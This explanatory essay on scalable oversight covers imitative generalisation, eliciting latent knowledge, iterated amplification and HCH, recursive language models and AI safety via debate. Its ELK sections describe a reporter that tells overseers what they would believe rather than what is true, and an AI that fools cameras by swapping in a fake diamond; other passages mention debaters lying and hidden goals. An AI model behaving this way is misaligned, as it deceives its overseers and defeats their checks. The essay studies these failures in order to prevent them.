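1. People with AI help propose many libraries, and developers train the generator to produce libraries like these from codes.
2. Developers train the reader model to predict, from a question and a code, what an assisted person would forecast using the library that the code generates. Another model learns to predict how plausible such a person would find that library.
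3. A search adjusts the code to get the best combination of plausibility and fit to the past questions, using the same score as for a short library.

During this training, the assistants or debaters look up passages by querying the generator. The search works only with codes, which may make it much easier, because it can adjust the numbers in a code slightly but can't do the same with words.

But a very compact code can't carry much information. A thousand 16-bit numbers hold 16,000 bits, about as much as one page of plain text (2,000 characters). The generator could expand them into a trillion words, but the search would have added only that one page of information from the past questions. Everything else would come from the generator, which learned it from people's proposals. To hold all that a large network learns from the data, the code might have to be about as large as the network's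 weights.

Christiano described training the generator as a separate open problem. The reader model is another weak point because it receives only the code and might learn to make predictions from it that the generated passages don't support. Developers would have to keep comparing its predictions with forecasts by people who had consulted the passages.

### A neural network with written annotations

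Barnes's alternative keeps the network and adds annotations on what its parts do, which might be that neuron 327 detects dog ears and that the final neuron shows whether the dog is a husky. People assume the annotations are correct and label new pictures by running the network. The search adjusts the weights and annotations together to find a combination that people consider plausible and that helps them label the past pictures correctly.

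This design lets some parts remain black boxes. The blind labeller no longer needs instructions for finding edges, because the network detects floppy ears, a tail or a fluffy coat. The written part can therefore be much shorter than a text that has to contain everything. The search can also start from a network already trained on the past data, which gives it a large head start over starting from scratch.

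The difficulty is making sure that the annotations are true. Suppose the final neuron adds 0.2 × ears, 0.3 × coat and 3 × neuron 58, where each input lies between 0 and 1, and the output is "husky" if the total is above 2. If neuron 58 is annotated as detecting snow, anyone can see the problem, because snow alone is enough to produce that output, and ears and coat together can never add more than 0.5. But if neuron 58 is annotated as detecting a wolf-like body, the same sum looks sensible. To find the mistake, a person has to check the inputs to neuron 58 and discover that it responds to white pixels in the bottom half of the picture.

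The false annotation does not worsen the fit, since the network labels the past pictures equally well either way. Only the judgement of plausibility can catch it. This weakens one of the proposal's main protections. When someone asked how imitative generalisation differed from training a model to explain its forecasts and penalising suspicious explanations, Barnes answered that such explanations need not match the reasoning behind the forecasts. A library is different because it is scored on the forecasts that people make with it. People using a text library have only its words to forecast from, but an annotated network's weights can supply most of the forecast, so a wrong annotation may go unnoticed. Barnes also said it was unclear what kind of annotations would let people use all the information in a network, or judge whether that information was plausible.

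### Christiano's change of mind and microscope AI

In 2020 Christiano imagined a library much larger than a neural network, which a network would somehow condense. About a year later he instead expected the library to be roughly the size of the weights of a network trained directly on the data, and to reflect that network's structure. A separate model that output all of that network's knowledge would not be enough.

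This worried him, because people have to be able to reason with the library, and a library that matches the network seems to need to closely resemble its weights. He wondered whether the proposal partly restated the original problem. For the time being he considered only an easier case, in which a person has plenty of time to study a library as large as the weights. If that could be solved, he expected the solution to be straightforward to extend to people with limited time.

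Geoffrey Irving, one of the inventors of debate, came to a similar view in April 2022. According to *Notes on Learning the Prior*, he called a library made of weights "a likely endpoint". He also said the library might have to contain a homomorphic image of the weights, a possibly simpler copy that preserves how the parts relate to one another.

If they are right, the library can start as a trained network. This makes it easier to match the network's accuracy but harder to understand the library, because it no longer consists of passages that anyone could read. In the ten-bills example, the human prior kept the first-letter rule from being chosen. A trained network may already contain such a rule, and people would then have to find it among the weights and recognise it as absurd.

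That job is close to interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. In a proposal called microscope AI, associated with the interpretability researcher Chris Olah, developers train a network, study what it has learned and pass that knowledge to people, who do the task themselves. Nobody uses the network directly, so a hidden goal inside it has less chance to cause harm, and people can remove parts that look wrong. An early tool, OpenAI Microscope, shows visualisations of every significant neuron and layer in several image networks. Barnes reports that the team behind it learned a lot from using it about how to tell dog breeds apart.

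Barnes described imitative generalisation as searching directly for something people can understand, whereas microscope AI trains a network first and extracts the understanding afterwards. Both need an understandable version of the network's knowledge to exist. *Notes on Learning the Prior* suggests that if the library has to be the weights, the first approach may turn into the second. In theory they would still differ, because microscope AI means looking for the snow shortcut after training has produced it, while a search that uses people's judgement could steer the weights away from it.

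Irving, commenting on those notes, doubted that interpretability tools could show people everything a model has learned. Much of that knowledge is statistical, and he thought the tools would have to simplify it for people to follow. He saw two ways to stay safe. Either the simplified picture is close enough to the model's own for the available safety margins, or a solution to the problem of eliciting latent knowledge lets developers restrict the model to acting on knowledge people can interpret.

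### Eliciting latent knowledge

Eliciting latent knowledge means getting a model to report what it knows about things people can't observe. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the problem with an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system, the predictor, predicts what the camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and the system chooses a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people. Keeping the diamond safe and replacing it with a convincing fake may produce the same video. To predict that video correctly, the predictor must somehow represent the swap. Developers therefore train another part, the reporter, to use the predictor's internal state to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

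They can train the reporter only on cases simple enough for people to know the answer. As with the questions about Alice's thoughts, a reporter could do well on these in two ways:

- A *direct translator* puts the predictor's knowledge into human terms. If the predictor keeps track of what is at every position in space, the translator finds where the diamond is and says whether that is inside the vault.
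- A *human simulator* looks at the predicted video, works out what a person watching it would believe, and gives that answer.

The human simulator and the direct translator both score 100% on 10,000 simple cases with correct labels, and their answers differ only when something fools people. If people mislabel 100 of the training cases in a predictable way, the human simulator reproduces those mistakes and still scores 100%. The direct translator scores 99%, so training favours the human simulator.

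Christiano and colleagues tried several ways to separate the two and looked for a counterexample to each. In one, a person operates the vault, tries to fool other people and then labels the cases truthfully. The operator might exploit one of a hundred known software flaws while an observer thinks of only three others, so a reporter that copies the observer would be wrong. But a reporter that copies someone thorough enough to check all hundred would pass the test and still miss an attack based on physics that no human knows.

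AI assistants could help people learn the missing physics, but training a network may take far fewer resources than acquiring such knowledge through anything like science. For example, training a network to predict how proteins fold may take far less compute than training one that can also explain why they fold that way.

Imitative generalisation is meant to close this gap by searching for the change in people's picture of the world that best improves their predictions. Christiano and colleagues found a counterexample, which they called ontology mismatch. The picture that predicts best might contain no diamonds or robbers. They compared this to receiving code that simulates our universe. People could run it and predict the video perfectly, but would still have to work out which part of the code represented a diamond. The researchers thought the right match might be obvious once found, but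 they had no general method for recognising it.

This may not matter for forecasts that people can check later. A library with no concept of heart failure could still predict who will return to hospital. But a doctor couldn't use it to learn whether a drug was damaging a patient's kidneys unless someone could find "kidney damage" in it. An annotated network has a smaller version of the same problem, because an annotation that reads "kidney damage" might mark actual kidney damage or only what a doctor would conclude from the chart.

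More data may never separate the two reporters, so researchers also tried to make training favour the honest one. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses rewarding reporters whose answers vary more, for instance in response to changes in the predictor's internal state. But a human simulator could use that state as a source of random numbers. If a person watching the video would put the chance of tampering at 10%, the simulator could report tampering in a random 10% of such cases. Its answers would then vary without revealing anything about which diamonds were fake.

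### Progress in 2025 and 2026

The clearest theoretical result, from *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026), is negative. The paper describes a model that reads temperature, rainfall and wind measurements and answers questions about the weather. The developers have no record of sunshine, so their feedback can't depend on whether the sun shone. An answer is truthful if it matches the world, and honest if it is the one the model considers most probable. The paper proves that, under suitable conditions, a model that knows enough is truthful exactly when it is honest. Rewarding truthful answers would then reward honesty too, but the developers can't do that for questions about sunshine.

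Two further theorems describe how training can produce a model that simulates its evaluator. If the evaluator makes mistakes that a model can learn to predict, every model that is fully capable at the training task simulates the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce a model that simulates it. For example, suppose an engineer correctly labels thousands of simple programs. A model trained on those labels might learn either to detect faulty code or to predict the engineer's verdict. The two kinds of model would behave differently only on code with flaws too subtle for the engineer to notice.

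The theorem doesn't give the probability that training produces a simulator, and that probability could be small. It covers only methods that evaluate a model by its behaviour and don't favour any one of several equally capable models. It also assumes that the model and the developers describe the world with the same variables, so it doesn't cover ontology mismatch. The definition of honesty also needs extending for forecasts. If a model assigns a 15% chance to a patient returning, the most probable outcome is that the patient stays home, so "no" counts as honest even though it leaves out the number the hospital needs.

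*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes drawing out a language model's hidden knowledge by training it under oversight of varying quality and telling it how good the oversight is. Developers then ask it to answer as if the evaluator were ideal. The proposal relies on earlier evidence that models can often estimate whether their own answers are right, and that their internal activations carry information about truth. But nobody can supply examples from an ideal evaluator. The model might learn to interpret "ideal" as having all the model's knowledge, which is what developers want, or as being a very careful person. If training rewards both interpretations equally, the impossibility theorem seems to apply here too.

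The theorem doesn't cover methods that look inside the model, and Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability to provide the feedback. They cite, for example, 2025 work that trains language models as activation oracles, which explain another model's internal activations. Developers can check an oracle's explanations only where they already know what the activations mean. Elsewhere, the oracle could act like the human simulator and give explanations that people would find convincing, whether or not they are correct.

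The theorem does not apply to the annotated network either, because people judge its parts as well as its answers. The network could therefore work, but someone still has to check the annotations. At one a minute, a person working without a break would need about 1,900 years to check a billion.

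## Forecasting from the library by amplification

One person can't read a trillion words or check a billion annotations, but a person with AI assistants may not need to. Each assistant could read a small part of the library and report back. Training the assistants is difficult because people can't mark answers that depend on more of the library than any marker has read, and many would. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposes a solution called iterated amplification, in which each generation of assistants helps a person train the next.

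### The training loop

The overseer is the person whose judgement the model learns to imitate. In its simplest form, each round has five steps:

1. The overseer takes a question and writes a smaller one whose answer would help.
2. A copy of the current model answers it. The overseer can ask several such questions in turn, using the earlier answers to choose the next one.
3. The overseer combines the answers into an answer to the original question.
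4. Developers train the model to give that final answer directly, without assistants. This step is distillation.
5. Copies of the improved model become the new assistants, and the next round begins.

The model starts by answering at random, so at first the overseer can answer only questions easy enough to do alone. Once the model can imitate those answers, the overseer can give it parts of slightly harder questions, and the model learns to answer the harder questions too. The model has more to learn as long as the overseer does better with its help than the model does alone.

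If the overseer asks ten questions each time, the model stands in for one person after the first round, 11 after the second (the overseer and ten assistants) and 111 after the third. After ten rounds, it would stand in for about 1.1 billion people if every imitation were perfect.

To save the overseer's time, Christiano and colleagues trained a second model to imitate how the overseer chooses questions and combines answers, and this model then ran most of the loop. Learning to do this should take fewer examples than learning to answer whole questions, since the assistants do the rest. But the second model needs constant retraining, because the overseer reacts to the assistants' answers, which keep changing.

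The standard for a good answer in this loop comes entirely from how the overseer splits questions and combines answers, so a forecast earns no reward for matching what happened. This is appropriate because the reader model is supposed to predict what an assisted person would conclude from the library. The search separately checks whether those conclusions fit the past.

### HCH, the ideal behind the loop

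If the rounds continued forever with perfect imitation, the model would answer as a person would if they could consult copies of themselves, each of whom could do the same. Christiano described this ideal in 2016 and called it HCH, for "humans consulting HCH". In his version, a man called Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine.

The definition is circular, and it works only if Hugh uses the machine sensibly. He has to answer what he can and split the rest into smaller questions, so that every chain ends at a question one copy of him can answer alone. If he passes on every question unchanged, no copy ever does any work. When a chain never ends, several sets of answers may fit the definition. One commenter imagined an answer so persuasive that anyone who reads it repeats it. Every copy that repeated it would be imitating Hugh correctly, even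 if the answer were nonsense.

HCH gives a fairly exact meaning to "the forecast a person would make after consulting the whole library". Christiano thought it was the best available way to specify a person's considered judgement, but he saw many problems with it, including limits on capability. A real system can't be more capable than the learner inside it, and he suspected that a system trained only to predict the assisted person would do worse than that learner could. Such a shortfall would matter here because the library's forecasts are supposed to match those of a network trained directly on the data. He was more hopeful about training for the assisted person's approval. He also saw a tension between capability and safety, since a more guarded Hugh would accomplish less but be more likely to get answers that reflect his interests.

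The approach assumes that hard judgements can be split into parts small enough for a person to handle, which is called factored cognition. In a discussion of HCH, someone asked what ten levels of people could achieve if each had one day and ten questions to ask. Another participant guessed that they could get from no calculus to general relativity, but admitted that most people were less optimistic. Such a tree contains about three million years of work, but the questioner pointed out that a day isn't enough for anyone in it even to become fluent in calculus.

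This disagreement depends on how much understanding people can pass on in short answers. Christiano and colleagues argue that amplification needs less than it seems to, because the model can still learn from ten copies of itself that together do only 10% better than one. The copies can work one after another when a task won't split into parallel parts. Organisations outperform individuals even though their members have rivalries and careers to protect, which the copies don't. But people in organisations spend years learning things they never write down, and the copies in the tree can't do that.

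### One forecast, split into parts

Suppose a hospital wants to know how likely a patient is to return within 30 days. The patient has had heart failure, has poor kidney function and is going home with a new drug. The overseer asks three questions, and assistants look up the answers in the library:

- *Base rate.* How often do patients return after a stay for heart failure? One assistant follows the library's index from heart disease to heart failure to readmission and finds a passage that gives 20%.
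- *Causes.* What changes the risk for this patient? Another assistant splits this in two. One passage says that poor kidney function multiplies the odds of returning by 1.6, and another says that the new drug multiplies them by 1.5.
- *Exceptions.* When would these figures mislead? A passage about the drug explains that it is risky mainly because it strains the kidneys. For patients with poor kidney function, the two factors overlap, and together they multiply the odds by 1.8.

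A chance of 20% means odds of 0.25. Multiplying by 1.8 gives odds of 0.45, or a chance of 31%. If the overseer had not asked about exceptions, the combined factor would have been 1.6 × 1.5 = 2.4, giving odds of 0.6 and a forecast of 38%. Nobody had to read more than a few passages, but the overseer had to suspect that the two causes might overlap. The model is meant to learn to suspect this, among other things, from the overseer.

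Christiano and colleagues sketch a much larger tree for comparing two designs for a city's transit system. To forecast how many people will use each design, assistants in one branch measure current use, correct for measurement errors and extrapolate the trend. Assistants in another branch look for similar projects and estimate how this one's costs would differ.

After training on many such trees, the model would forecast 31% in one step, perhaps without working through base rates, causes and exceptions. Christiano and colleagues expect a trained model to find its own methods. They consider this an advantage because solving a problem in separate pieces can be much less efficient than considering it as a whole. But the fast model's answer comes with no tree to inspect. Developers can check its answers against the slow process on a random sample of questions, though such samples miss rare failures.

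### Two billion pages, and steps that go wrong

A library of a trillion words fills two billion pages of 500 words each. If every page of an index offers ten choices, an assistant can reach any page in the library in about ten steps, because ten successive choices can distinguish ten billion pages. A question about the whole library takes far more work. To find out how many of its claims rest on a single hospital's records, assistants would have to read all two billion pages, then combine the results ten at a time in another 220 million steps. At a hundredth of a cent per page, the reading alone would cost $200,000. Checking whether any two pages contradict each other could require comparing 2 × 10¹⁸ pairs.

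Errors add up as well. If each step is 99% reliable and all of them are needed, the chance that everything goes right is:

10 steps: 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 90%

100 steps: 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

The forecast above used four passages. At ten steps each, that makes 40 steps, which all succeed 67% of the time.

Asking three assistants to do each step and taking the majority answer would make each step 99.97% reliable if their mistakes were independent, and all hundred steps would then succeed 97% of the time. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. If all three always fail together, the success rate stays at 37%.

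The arithmetic is stricter than forecasting requires in one respect, because some mistakes do little damage. If the right forecast is 31% and the overseer says 38%, the expected Brier score rises by only about 0.005. A mistake in navigating the index is worse, because it could return the base rate for another disease. An overseer who knows roughly what to expect would notice a base rate of 90% but probably not one of 25%.

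### The first experiments

The 2018 experiments tested the loop on five kinds of puzzle. In one, the model saw a rule for shuffling 64 items and had to work out where an item would end up after up to 63 shuffles. The answer for 40 shuffles comes from applying the answer for 20 shuffles twice, and so on down to a single shuffle, which the model could look up. In another, it had to find the shortest route between two points in a network.

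A short program stood in for the overseer and always split the puzzles validly. Amplification needed between 6,000 and 24,000 examples of the program's decisions, depending on the puzzle, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of questions with correct answers. The model learned the puzzles almost as quickly by amplification as by ordinary training, though each question took about twice as much computation. Small errors carried upwards, because a right answer at one level required several right answers at the level below.

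These results show that a model can learn from its own assisted answers without the process failing. The experiments tested accuracy, not human oversight. Christiano and colleagues pointed out that an experiment in which a program splits the problems can't show whether people could split real ones. They also noted that developers must train the model on a range of questions wide enough to include every smaller question an overseer might ask. For a library about everything, that range would be enormous.

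In a later experiment with human overseers, *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained versions of GPT-3 to summarise books, mostly novels, that averaged over 100,000 words. The model could read only about 1,500 words at a time, so a program cut each book into sections. The model summarised each section, then summarised batches of those summaries until one summary was left for the whole book. At every level, people wrote example summaries or chose the better of two. They saw only the text the model had been given, which above the lowest level was other summaries. Having people read entire books instead would have made each training example more than 50 times as expensive.

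For the final test, two people read each of 40 popular books published in 2020, wrote their own summaries and rated the other summaries. More than 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 out of 7, and more than 15% scored 5. On average they were much worse than the human summaries, and many read like lists of events. Scores for whole books were clearly lower than scores for any single step. The people who judged a step couldn't penalise it for mistakes in the summaries it was built from.

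Some of the failures came from cutting up the text. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the heroine's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that this is for a dance, but the model saw only the passage and reported a marriage proposal. Wu and colleagues also worried about clues in a mystery that seem trivial until the end, and about resentment that builds through details too small for any chapter summary to mention. Forecasting from a library could fail in the same way if the evidence for a slow change in a disease were spread thinly over thousands of pages.

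This remains good evidence that people can supervise work on a text they haven't read, but it isn't a full test of iterated amplification. The program always split the books in the same way, so nobody had to decide what to ask, and the researchers did not train a final model to summarise a whole book in one step. Training at higher levels was also difficult, and models trained only on the first part of the tree did about as well as those trained on all of it. The library would need a much taller tree, because shrinking a trillion words to a thousand takes nine rounds of tenfold compression.

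### Recursive language models

Since 2025, language models have become good enough to choose how to split a long text. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) store the text in a programming environment outside the model. The main model receives only a few details, such as the text's length and its opening words. It writes code to search the text, cut it into pieces and send the pieces to other models. The code also stores their answers, so the main model never has to read them all.

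In the main tests, GPT-5 split the input and the smaller GPT-5-mini read the pieces. At a depth of 1, the assistants can't call assistants of their own, and each further level lets them delegate once more. The table gives scores out of 100.

| Task and length in tokens (word fragments) | GPT-5 alone | Code, no assistants | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer from a few of 1,000 documents (6–11 million) | 0.0 | 88.0 | 91.3 | 92.0 | 92.0 |
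| Classify nearly every entry and add up the results (131,000) | 44.0 | 36.0 | 56.0 | 56.5 | 58.0 |
| Find all pairs of entries that meet a condition (32,000) | 0.1 | 43.9 | 58.0 | 65.5 | 76.0 |

The first task resembles looking up a base rate in the library. GPT-5 alone scored zero because the documents didn't fit into its input. Once it could search them with code, adding assistants helped little. An ordinary coding agent that kept the documents in a file did slightly better, scoring 94.0. A run with one level of assistants cost 99 cents on average, compared with an estimated $1.50 to $2.75 for GPT-5-mini to read everything once.

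Assistants helped much more on the other two tasks, which resemble questions about the whole library. A keyword search can't classify a sentence by its meaning, so a model has to read each one. The gains from greater depth are less certain, since the second task has only 50 questions and the third only 20. The texts in these two tasks were also short, and even the first task's 11 million tokens are only about a hundred-thousandth of a trillion-word library.

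Deeper recursion can also make results worse. With the open model Qwen3-Coder, the score on the second task fell from 48.0 at depth 1 to 26.0 at depth 2. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to errors in the code it wrote, which multiplied when its assistants wrote code too. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), a replication with two other open models, DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2, similarly found that deeper recursion led the models to make redundant calls and return badly formatted answers, and greatly increased the time and text they used. Newer models may make fewer such mistakes, but a library needs far more than two levels of recursion.

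How a model splits a problem also matters. On a set of long reasoning problems, GPT-5.2 alone solved 38.7%, a recursive version solved 50.6%, and the recursive version with hints on how to split the problems solved 65.6%. Without hints, recursion cut the share solved from 40.4% to 11.0% in computer science and from 26.0% to 5.6% in mathematics. With hints, the shares rose to 46.0% and 32.0%. This supports the idea that an overseer who knows how to divide a problem could teach the model something useful.

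Other researchers train models to delegate as part of their reasoning. In *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026), a model writes out a smaller problem and pauses while another run of the same model solves it and returns only the answer. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) uses the same design and reports that the models also work on problems outside their training domain. Forecasting new kinds of questions requires that ability. The design is close to HCH because each copy sees only its own question, but it also recreates the conditions in which GPT-3 mistook a dance for a marriage proposal.

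All this work on recursion tests accuracy. The models choose how to split the problem, read the pieces and combine the results, and researchers compare the final answer with a known correct one, so no person has to decide whether to believe an answer that nobody can check. Still, the results make the mechanical part of amplification, finding and combining passages in a text too long to read, look much more practical than it did in 2018.

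### Which questions survive being split

Splitting a text can lose information in three ways, which Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, treat as separate factors. The pieces may not contain what the answer needs once they are apart, the model that combines the reports may do it badly, and the models that read the pieces may make mistakes. The share of the ideal score that survives is the product of the three:

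share kept = splitting × combining × reading

If each of the three factors is 90%, their product is 73%. A better reader improves only the last factor, so a question that depends on connections between distant passages stays hard however good the assistants are.

The right instructions can sometimes keep assistants from leaving out information the overseer needs. Suppose someone wants the second-smallest number in a long list, and two assistants have the pieces (1, 5, 9) and (2, 7, 8). If each reports its second-smallest number, the overseer gets 5 and 7 but not the right answer, 2. If each reports its two smallest, the overseer can find it. In the experiments, a planning model corrected the instructions in this way, and scores rose. An overseer consulting a library would have to anticipate such problems without knowing the answer.

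On texts of up to 128,000 tokens, splitting helped with finding numbers, answering questions and summarising, because models lose accuracy as their input grows. Weaker models that read in pieces often beat a stronger one that read everything at once. Splitting failed when the models had to identify an unnamed speaker from a long dialogue, because the clues were spread throughout. Xu, Zhu and colleagues also prove that splitting must do better on long enough texts if a single model's losses grow faster than linearly with length and each piece adds only a limited loss. But the losses in the proof are logarithms, so a small fixed loss per piece compounds, as with the 99% steps above. Splitting could therefore beat reading everything at once and still do very badly. These experiments, too, measured only accuracy.

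*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) brought people back into the process. The experiment used the 191 questions on which GPT-5-mini was least confident, from a larger set covering expert knowledge, long texts, fact-finding and deception. The model split each question into about nine parts and answered them. People recruited online answered the parts on which the model's confidence was below 80%, about a fifth of the total. The model then combined the answers into a final answer.

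Accuracy rose by 25 percentage points on questions about long texts and by 10 on fact-finding, but fell by 42 on difficult science questions. These groups of questions were small, with only about 15 science questions in the set of 191, and the participants weren't experts. People answered just 0.5% of the parts into which the long-text questions were split, so they probably contributed little to the largest gain. On the full test set of 952 questions, the model scored 68.9% alone, at most 69.2% when combined with people who worked on split questions, and 69.3% when combined with people who had no AI help.

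The result on deception is the most worrying for amplification, because people can't catch a problem that the parts they receive leave out. Participants had to judge whether someone, in some cases an AI, was behaving deceptively, and splitting the question didn't improve their judgments on any of the three sets. The model had divided up the topic of the conversation. If an AI gave gardening advice, the parts covered gardening and not whether the AI was acting suspiciously.

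In iterated amplification, the overseer splits the question and combines the answers, while models answer the parts. This experiment almost reversed those roles. An overseer might have asked the right question, but a model trained to imitate the overseer's questions, as one was in 2018, could make the same mistake. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) lists iterated amplification among methods that nobody had yet evaluated on realistic tasks, and the book summaries tested only part of it. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) still describes two questions as open: which tasks split usefully, and how to keep the purpose of oversight intact when they are split.

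### Why not let the assistants browse the raw data?

Christiano's critic had suggested that assistants could consult the past data directly. For the hospital, that would mean searching 118 million patient records. One reader asked Barnes whether the library made the answers safer or only made the method more capable.

Barnes replied that the two are hard to separate. Suppose a model can answer a question only because it has learned from a huge body of data. People using amplification alone must either go through the data again for each such question, which is very slow, refuse to rely on the model's answer, which wastes what it learned, or hope that the answer is right, which is unsafe. A library is meant to give them what the model learned in a form they can consult.

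The heart failure forecast used four facts about patients in general: the base rate, the effects of poor kidney function and of the drug, and the overlap between them. If finding each fact takes one pass through the records, a single forecast without a library requires reading 472 million records. Fitting a library also takes a lot of computation, but developers do it only once. Even if fitting took 1,000 passes, the library would have saved that much reading after 250 forecasts.

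The number of readings rises much faster when one search requires another inside it. To decide whether the drug caused a particular patient's return, an assistant may need to know how the disease usually progresses, which takes another full pass. Doing this for every patient means about 1.4 × 10¹⁶ readings. Barnes therefore expected a library to make new questions answerable as well as reduce the work needed for old ones. Barnes said that without a library, debate would need branches as large as the entire dataset at arbitrary points. The same reasoning applies to a tree of assistants.

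The assistants could avoid some of this work by saving and reusing their answers. But a large store of saved answers is already a kind of library, and someone would have to decide which answers to believe. Some questions don't need a library, because only a handful of past cases matter and the assistants can read those directly.

A library also doesn't make the assistants trustworthy. According to a note to *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')*, people need a model that is aligned, meaning that it shares their aims, and capable enough to work through the library and show them the relevant parts. In the heart failure example, an assistant that left out the passage on overlapping risks would raise the forecast from 31% to 38%, even though every passage the overseer saw was accurate.

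## Forecasting from the library by debate

An assistant may leave out an important passage, so debate adds a second AI that wins if it finds the omission.

### The rules

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, described a game for two AI debaters and a judge:

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each states an answer. They are free to choose, and may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
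4. The judge reads the exchange and picks one winner.

The debate is zero-sum. The judge might be told to choose the debater who said the most useful true thing. Developers train the debaters by self-play, the method used to train the Go program AlphaZero. One model plays both sides and learns from its wins and losses. Both sides argue equally poorly at first, so they improve together. After training, the model can answer questions without a debate.

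The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, each debater does best by telling the truth as convincingly as it can. Irving and colleagues think the claim needs testing, since it may hold only for some questions and judges.

"AI safety via debate" illustrates the game with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob until Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The debate goes on until one side has nothing left that would change the judge's mind. If Alice switches to Hawaii halfway through, she loses, because she has conceded that her first answer wasn't the best. A debater also loses if the opponent refutes one of its points, even if the others stand.

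### Why one path can settle a whole tree

The debaters' possible statements and replies form an enormous tree, and the judge sees a single path through it. That path is informative because each debater chooses the strongest move it can find at every branch. If Bob had a better objection to Alaska, he would have used it. Similarly, a beginner who can't evaluate a single move in Go can watch two professionals play, count the score at the end and get a fair idea of who is stronger.

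In the previous section, finding out how many of the library's claims rest on one hospital's records meant having assistants read all two billion pages. In a debate, Alice could instead state a total and a count for each of the library's ten main parts. The judge checks that the counts add up to the total. If the total is wrong, at least one of the ten counts must be wrong too, so Bob picks one and Alice splits it into ten smaller counts. After about ten rounds they are arguing about one page, and the judge reads it. Irving and colleagues use a similar procedure, with halves instead of tenths, to count prime numbers. Debate spares the judge almost all the reading, but Alice still has to know the right counts and Bob has to know which one is wrong.

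Their main theoretical result describes how far this can go. Suppose the judge is a computer program H whose running time grows only as a polynomial (such as the square or cube) of the length of the question q. Working alone, it can solve the problems in the class called P. If one adviser can hand it a solution to check, it can handle the larger class NP. With two debaters, Alice is right if she has a first statement such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a second statement, and so on until the judge decides for her:

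∃x₁ ∀y₁ ∃x₂ ∀y₂ … H(q, x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂, …) = 1

Here ∃ means "there is", ∀ means "for every", the x's are Alice's statements, and the y's are Bob's. If the number of rounds can also grow polynomially, formulas of this kind can express every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE includes playing any game of limited length perfectly and counting the items in collections far too large to list.

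The theorem assumes that the debaters play perfectly and have unlimited computing power, and that the judge never misapplies the rules. Irving and colleagues call it an analogy and don't expect real systems to solve everything in PSPACE. The theorem shows that a weak judge doesn't by itself limit which questions a debate can settle, but a trained model may still fail to find the right moves, and people may fail to follow them.

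Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, asked how little of a debate the judge has to read. In one procedure, cross-examination, Alice writes out every step of a computation and Bob points to a step that he says is wrong. The judge checks only that step. For a computation of s logical operations, the judge reads at most log₂(s) + 3 bits. With a trillion operations, that is about 43 bits, of which 40 locate the disputed step, one gives its result and two give its inputs. They also proved that if debate can efficiently decide a type of question, it can do so with a judge who reads a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the question's length.

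These debaters are also all-powerful, so Bob can always find the false step. A real debater may know that an argument is wrong but be unable to say where. This is known as the problem of obfuscated arguments.

### Debating over a library

For forecasts, Christiano changed the question to what the debaters should predict about x if everything in Z is true. The judge can't see Z, so the debaters have to quote from it. Irving and colleagues had already suggested that debaters could reveal small parts of a question too large to show anyone, such as a picture of the sky with ten billion pixels. They added that this works only if the debaters can't lie about the part they reveal. For example, a debate about whether a coin landed heads isn't useful if the judge never sees the coin.

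In later experiments, a simple program enforces this by marking each quotation as verified if it matches the source exactly and unverified if it doesn't. The judge is instructed to trust only verified quotations. If a model generates the library on demand, the program would have to request the passage again, and the model would have to return the same words every time.

Taking the library as true makes the judge's task easier in one way, because the debaters can't argue over whether a passage is right. But they can still quote passages that conflict. The judge also has to set aside their own beliefs, and Irving and colleagues worry that people tend to judge arguments by whether they already agree with the conclusion.

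Even a verified quotation can mislead. In an invented debate about the heart failure patient, Alice forecasts a 31% chance of readmission and Bob 38%. Bob quotes the passages on the base rate, poor kidney function and the new drug. Alice quotes the passage on the overlap between the two risks, which supports her lower figure.

Bob replies with another quotation: "The drug's effect does not depend on the patient's other conditions." The program marks it as verified because that exact sentence is in the library. A judge who had to decide now would have two passages that seem to contradict each other, and might well choose Bob. Alice then quotes the sentence just before Bob's: "The following analysis leaves out patients with poor kidney function." Bob would need a passage that covers such patients, and there isn't one. The judge therefore chooses 31%, after reading six short passages from a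 trillion-word library.

Alice looks for the exception because it wins her the debate, whereas in amplification the overseer had to think of asking about exceptions. Irving and colleagues consider this an advantage of debate, which can work even when no person could think of the right smaller question. But Alice has to know that the exception exists. If the analysis's exclusions were in a note a thousand pages away and she missed it, Bob could win using only accurate quotations. He would also have had a good chance of winning if the rules had given him the last word.

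A debater may also argue that the library doesn't settle the question. The judge should reward this only if the debater can defend it, because otherwise debaters could safely give this answer to every question. If Alice said that the library has nothing on this combination of risks, Bob could refute her by quoting a single passage about it.

### Experiments with a hidden source

Irving and colleagues ran the first test with pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network trained to recognise a digit from a few of its pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time when it saw six random pixels and 48.2% when it saw four. In the debate, both players saw the whole picture. One named the true digit and the other a false one, and they took turns revealing pixels to the judge, which then chose between the two digits. The honest player won 88.9% of games with six pixels and 85.2% with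 four, even though the researchers counted a game as lost if any of the nine possible lies would have worked.

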